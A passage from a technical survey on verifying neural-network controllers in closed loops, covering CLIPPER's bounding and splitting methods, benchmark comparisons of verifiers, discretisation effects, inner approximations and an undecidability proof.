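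CLIPPER can enclose a nonlinear term of the plant that depends on several variables, such as speed and heading. It places a grid over the current states and computes a safe lower and upper value for the term at each grid point. It then joins these values with flat pieces to form one surface below the term and one above it. Finally, it replaces each surface with a single plane, because the backward pass can only carry linear bounds.

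The function x² on [0, 2] shows how this works, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2:

1. The upper values are 0, 1 and 4, since straight lines between points on the curve lie above it.
2. These lines rise at most 0.25 above the curve, so the lower values are −0.25, 0.75 and 3.75.
3. CLIPPER picks a slope, say 2, and shifts a line of that slope until it clears every grid value. This gives 2x − 1.25 ≤ x² ≤ 2x, a gap of 1.25.
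4. If CLIPPER splits the interval at 1, it can use a slope of 1 on the left and 3 on the right. The gap on each side is then only 0.25.

The bounds are valid for any slope, so CLIPPER can look for good slopes by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for neurons.

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER's planes with the usual approach of breaking each term into elementary operations. They used a unicycle model, whose plant contains the speed times the sine and cosine of the heading, and allowed no splits. After 15 steps, CROWN's own rules for the elementary operations gave a set 3.3 times smaller in volume than CLIPPER's planes did, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. The planes therefore save time, which CLIPPER can use for splitting.

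### Splitting neurons and intermediate states

CLIPPER starts with one problem that covers every allowed starting state, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take an open problem and compute linear bounds on the graph.
2. If the bounds prove the claim, close the problem. If the search finds a real counterexample, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise, estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound, using the gradient of the bound.
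4. Make the most promising split and add the two smaller problems to the list.

The claim holds once no problems are left. A split either fixes an unstable neuron as on or off in one copy of the network, or cuts the range of a state variable at any time step. A cut at step 15, for example, creates one problem for the runs below the cut and another for the runs above it. In each problem, the plant and network bounds apply to a smaller set from that step on. Cutting only the starting set has a less direct effect, because the parts may have grown large again by step 15.

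Akinwande and colleagues measured the benefit on two systems. They let CLIPPER create 96 parts, first by cutting only the starting set and then by cutting at any step.

| System | Cuts | Time | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | start only | 86 s | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle | any step | 108 s | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | start only | 2,272 s | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | any step | 2,619 s | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

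Cutting at any step made the final volume 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller and took 15% to 25% longer.

### Concrete and symbolic modes

CLIPPER has two modes for handling successive control steps. Its default "concrete" mode bounds one step, draws a box around the result and starts the next step from that box. It runs the branch-and-bound procedure twice for each state variable, once for each end of the variable's interval. Like the procedure in the tutorial, this mode avoids the dependency loss of a range-based method but not the wrapping effect.

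In the "symbolic" mode, CLIPPER carries linear bounds back to the starting state, as in the calculation of p₄. This preserves the links between time steps, except for what the linear bounds fail to capture. CLIPPER uses this mode only at steps where the boxes are too large to prove the claim.

The symbolic mode cannot replace the concrete one, because it needs limits on every plant term before it can enclose the term between planes, and those limits come from the boxes of a concrete run. If the boxes are very large, the planes are loose, and so are the symbolic bounds. When CLIPPER splits the set of states at some step, it therefore restarts the concrete run from each part to get tighter planes for that part.

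Even in symbolic mode, CLIPPER reports each reachable set as a box. Akinwande and colleagues call this its main limitation. They suggest it is why CORA, whose sets can tilt, did better on the unicycle and on a robot navigation problem, where the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns.

On the competition benchmarks, CLIPPER never split a neuron. It always estimated a larger improvement from splitting a state, because most of the error came from the bounds on the plant. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven of them were unstable during the first concrete run.

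## How often do verifiers still fail to decide, and what does an undecided verdict mean?

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other verifiers on 12 problems from the 2025 competition. CLIPPER solved ten of them, including any that another tool solved, though "solved" covers two different results.

For eight of the problems, "solved" means that the tool proved the claim. The claims in the other four appear to be false in the version tested, because random runs from the starting set violated them. A tool counted as having solved one of these four if it finished computing the reachable sets. Akinwande and colleagues kept these problems to compare speed and tightness, and switched off the counterexample searches in CORA and CROWN-Reach because a search could have ended a run early.

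| Tool | Solved | Claims proved (of 8) | Sets computed for false claims (of 4) | No result | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

"No result" includes crashes as well as sets that were too loose. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify solved every problem they could attempt. Seven of the eight they could not attempt have sigmoid or tanh controllers, which neither tool can encode.

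No tool solved the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking problem. Akinwande and colleagues count both among the eight true claims, but the only evidence is that random runs found no violation.

### A discretised plant is a different system

The competition's plants evolve in continuous time. Akinwande and colleagues approximated them with Euler steps of length δ, so their verdicts apply only to the discretised systems.

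Tora shows how much this can matter. Without the arm's weak effect, the cart follows ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁, and x₁² + x₂² stays constant. One Euler step increases it:

(x₁ + δx₂)² + (x₂ − δx₁)² = (1 + δ²)(x₁² + x₂²).

With δ = 0.5, ten steps roughly triple the distance of (x₁, x₂) from the origin. Two of the Tora problems require the cart to reach a target about as far from the origin as its starting point. The cart does reach it in continuous time, as CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved in the 2026 competition. After discretisation, the cart swings too wide, and the arm's push is too weak to correct this. The single-pendulum claim is also true in continuous time and false after discretisation. Only the airplane claim is false in both versions.

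The same arithmetic casts doubt on the result for the remaining Tora problem, where the state must stay between −2 and 2. The paper's appendix gives a step of δ = 1. With that step, x₁ would be below −2.3 after three steps from every starting state, whatever the network does. Yet the results table lists five tools as having proved the claim. The experiment most likely used a shorter step than the appendix states, because otherwise all five proofs are wrong.

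Discretisation may also have made some problems harder for the tools. In the competition, CORA proved the quadrotor claim for continuous motion in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach proved it in 58 minutes, but neither could prove the discretised version. CROWN-Reach settled 11 of the same 12 problems in the competition but solved only four in this comparison. Because it has no discrete mode, Akinwande and colleagues had to modify its source code, so its low score is weak evidence about the original tool.

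### Results in continuous time

The 2026 competition reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025. Some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, so there are 23 claims. The table counts verdicts from the 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues. The row for NNV, which took part only in 2025, comes from Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

| Tool | Proved | Falsified | No verdict on the full claim |
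|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CORA | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| NNV (2025) | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 17 |

The last column includes both failures and claims that a tool's developers did not report on. JuliaReach returned "unknown" for two claims and could not verify a third, but its developers reported nothing on the other five. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attributed all eight of NNV's missing verdicts to conservativeness.

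Of the 23 claims, 21 were settled by at least one tool. The exceptions are docking and CartPole, the pole-balancing problem. The verdicts hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, and the main progress was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

CartPole's controller reads the state every 0.02 seconds and the claim covers ten seconds, so the analysis must cover 500 control steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent steps make the computed sets more conservative. CORA proved the claim only after its developers shrank the starting range of every variable to 40% of its original width.

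The docking claim requires the spacecraft's speed to stay within 0.2 + 0.002054d, where d is its distance from the target. Both competition reports attribute the failures to this nonlinear limit. The spacecraft can also start very close to the limit. In the worst case, its starting speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a slightly loose enclosure can touch the unsafe set. JuliaReach proved the claim when its developers halved the range of starting speeds, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198.

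Besides the small margin, another difficulty is that CORA's computed set grows rapidly over the 40 seconds, although simulated runs look stable. Jafarpour and colleagues reported a docking proof with ReachMM, but none of the competition's tools produced one in 2025 or 2026.

### Braking from camera images

The competition's networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Akinwande and colleagues also tried the emergency braking system that Cai, Fan and Bak had studied. Its controller takes camera images as input, and a second network generates each image from the distance to the obstacle and four random variables that change at every control step.

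Cai, Fan and Bak divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. In 3,868 of them, 5,000 simulations per cell found no crash, but attempts to prove safety by unrolling up to three control steps failed. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these cells, leaving 2,752 undecided, or 27.5% of the state space. The experiments took 120 GPU hours.

One of the three arguments that Akinwande and colleagues used relies only on the controller's output range, which is 0 to 1 for the braking command. Even at 0, drag slows the car at every step, so a cell is safe if the car would stop in time without braking. Checking this takes microseconds per cell because it does not involve analysing the network.

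### Which errors remain?

Not all of these failures come from dependency loss. CORA and CLIPPER both keep a link between state and command, yet neither proved the discretised quadrotor or docking claim. Wrapping and loose bounds on the plant still affect CLIPPER. CORA also failed on the discretised airplane and attitude control problems, which have 12 and 6 state variables respectively. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the computing resources its sets require, which grow with the number of state variables and the size of the network. Long horizons, like CartPole's, give any remaining error more steps to grow.

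How a controller was trained also affects whether a verifier can reach a verdict. The navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same structure for the same robot. Its designers trained one on individual states and the other on sets of states, to make it more robust to small input errors. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds, but for the other it took 412 seconds and had to split the starting set. CROWN-Reach used 25 cells for the robust controller and 640 for the other. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller, although both are safe. An engineer who gets an undecided verdict can therefore consider retraining the network as well as changing the verifier.

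Jafarpour and colleagues class NNV as range-based, but in 2025 it proved that Tora stays between −2 and 2 for 20 control steps. A method that uses only the output range and never divides the states cannot prove this for the simplified Tora system. NNV therefore probably kept some link between state and command or divided the states.

### Searching for a real violation

After an undecided verdict, the most direct way to check whether the system is really unsafe is to look for a run that violates the safety claim. Extreme starting states are a good place to begin. For one double pendulum controller, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every state variable and found a violation within 18 control steps. CORA and CROWN-Reach also falsified this claim.

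A counterexample disproves the claim as written, but that claim may not describe the danger that matters. In the competition's version of VerticalCAS, for example, the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The claim is that the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. The competition tests each descent rate under two assumptions about how the pilot responds, which gives eight cases. CORA and CROWN-Reach falsified five of them.

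But the pilot can accelerate upwards by at most 10.7 feet per second squared. If the aircraft starts out descending at 28.5 feet per second, it will still be less than 98 feet above the intruder after two seconds, even if the pilot immediately pulls up at this rate, so no controller could satisfy the claim. At 25.5 feet per second, the same is true for some of the starting altitudes. Therefore, no network could satisfy the claim in four of the five falsified cases.

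These runs are not near collisions either, because the aircraft do not lose horizontal separation for 25 seconds. The results do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's VerticalCAS proof, which concerns the vertical distance when the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

A search that finds no violation is more informative when it covers the region where the enclosure touches the unsafe set, but it still doesn't prove safety.

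### Bounding the reachable set from inside

An inner approximation can prove that a system reaches an unsafe state without identifying the run that gets there. Goubault and Putot compute theirs from bounds on slopes. In one dimension, suppose that a function f gives the next state, that the current state lies within r of c, and that the slope of f lies between two positive numbers m and M. Moving from the centre to either end then changes f by at least mr and at most Mr. Since f is continuous, it takes every value in between. Its range therefore contains the first of these intervals and lies inside the second:

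[f(c) − mr, f(c) + mr] and [f(c) − Mr, f(c) + Mr].

The earlier nonlinear loop, x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1x_t² − 0.5x_t with x between −1 and 1, has a slope between 0.3 and 0.7, and f(0) = 0. These facts give an inner interval of [−0.3, 0.3] and an outer interval of [−0.7, 0.7]. The true range is [−0.4, 0.6].

| Unsafe states begin at | Verdict from the two intervals | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | unsafe | unsafe |
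| 0.5 | undecided | unsafe |
| 0.65 | undecided | safe |
| 0.8 | safe | safe |

Inner approximations are often harder to obtain than outer ones. If the slope might be zero, m is 0 and the inner interval shrinks to a point. The tool also computes f(c) only to within some error, and if this error is too large, the inner interval is empty. In nine of Goubault and Putot's ten test problems, at least one state variable had no usable inner interval.

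Separate inner intervals also do not show which values occur together. A car that certainly reaches a dangerous position and certainly reaches a dangerous speed may still never do both at once. Goubault and Putot's tool, RINO, avoids this problem because it can also compute joint inner sets for two or three variables.

### Rerunning the analysis

When a second tool proves a claim that the first tool left undecided, the first tool's verdict was conservative. For example, CORA returned "unknown" for a double pendulum with the less robust of its two controllers, but CROWN-Reach proved the claim by splitting the starting set into 225 cells, and JuliaReach proved it with 72.

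The same check applies to the 2019 Tora experiment, where the combination of Flow* and Sherlock broke down after two control steps. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the safety claim for the larger starting box with a controller of the same size, in 9, 3 and 66 seconds respectively. If the controller is the same, the 2019 failure was conservative, because that system was safe.

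Shrinking the starting set can show how far a tool is from a proof. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor claim when its developers made the starting ranges of six variables 100 times narrower, which shows that its method needs a large improvement to prove the original claim. CORA proved the claim on the full starting set, so the system is known to be safe.

An engineer can also reduce one source of error at a time, for example by computing tighter output ranges, keeping the controller's formula, replacing boxes with tilted sets, or using more accurate bounds on the plant. If one change turns "unknown" into "verified", the claim is proved, and that error had been large enough to prevent the proof.

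A source of error may matter even if removing it doesn't change the verdict. For the cart with a position and a speed, keeping the controller's formula while still using boxes cut the position's half-width after four steps from 24.75 to 4.75. This removed most of the excess, but if positions beyond 2 are unsafe, the verdict is still undecided. It is therefore better to compare the sizes of the sets than the verdicts alone.

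### No verifier can decide every case

Better tools will reduce the number of undecided cases but cannot eliminate them. Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can determine, for every closed loop, whether it ever reaches a given set of states. This holds even for a trivial plant whose next state is the network's output.

Their proof uses a simple kind of program called a two-counter machine. It has numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops the program. No algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it ever stops.

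Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network that executes one line of the program at each control step. The state consists of the current line number p and the two counters. For each line ℓ, a small part of the network calculates

r = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1), a = ReLU(r − 2·ReLU(r − 1)).

For whole numbers p, the result a is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. If line ℓ is "add one to the first counter", the network adds a to that counter and to p, so the instruction takes effect only when the program is at that line. Other instructions work similarly.

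Let a state be unsafe if p is the line that stops the program. The loop reaches an unsafe state exactly when the program stops, so a verifier that could decide every loop could also decide whether any given program stops. The network needs only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. With more inputs and outputs, one hidden layer is enough.

The difficulty here comes from the unlimited number of steps, and more precise sets would not help. The loop starts from a single known state, and the verifier knows the whole input-output mapping, so there is no dependency loss or wrapping.

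The result also implies that every sound verifier must fail to prove some safe loops safe over unlimited time. A simulation would eventually reveal any unsafe loop, so if a sound verifier could eventually prove every safe loop of this kind safe, running the two together would settle every case, which no algorithm can do.

This theorem does not explain the undecided verdicts in the competition, because all of those claims cover a limited time. With the trivial plant and a fixed number of steps, the unrolled loop is just a larger ReLU network, and an exact solver can decide any claim about it given enough time. This argument does not extend to the nonlinear plants in many of the benchmarks.

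### When the network passes but the loop is unsafe

Conversely, a loop can be unsafe even when its network meets a specification. Suppose the cart with x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t has the controller u = −2.5x. A verifier could prove that this controller always pushes the cart towards the mark at x = 0. This property is stronger than an output range because it links the command to the state. But the cart overshoots the mark by more each time, moving from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25.

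Whether the loop is safe also depends on how often the controller runs. If the same controller updated its command continuously, the cart would follow ẋ = −2.5x and settle at the mark. The competition's single pendulum shows the opposite effect. When the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach prove the safety claim. The immrax developers assume continuous updates, and their simulation from a corner of the starting set violates the claim. The network and the pendulum are the same in both cases, so a claim about the network alone could not distinguish the two cases.

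The near mid-air collisions that Bak and Tran found with ACAS Xu are the best-known practical example of such a loop. Their analysis avoids output ranges by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the network. The verifier runs the network once at each grid point and records the exact command. All states that round to the same point get the same command, so there is no dependency loss within a cell. *CAREER* (Bak, 2024) describes the general approach as combining reachability analysis with running the network on many inputs in batches. Like other grid methods, the approach is meant for networks with few inputs.

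*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* proposes the ACAS Xu networks as a closed-loop benchmark and specifies safety properties and several sets of assumptions about the system. The 2026 competition included VerticalCAS but not ACAS Xu.
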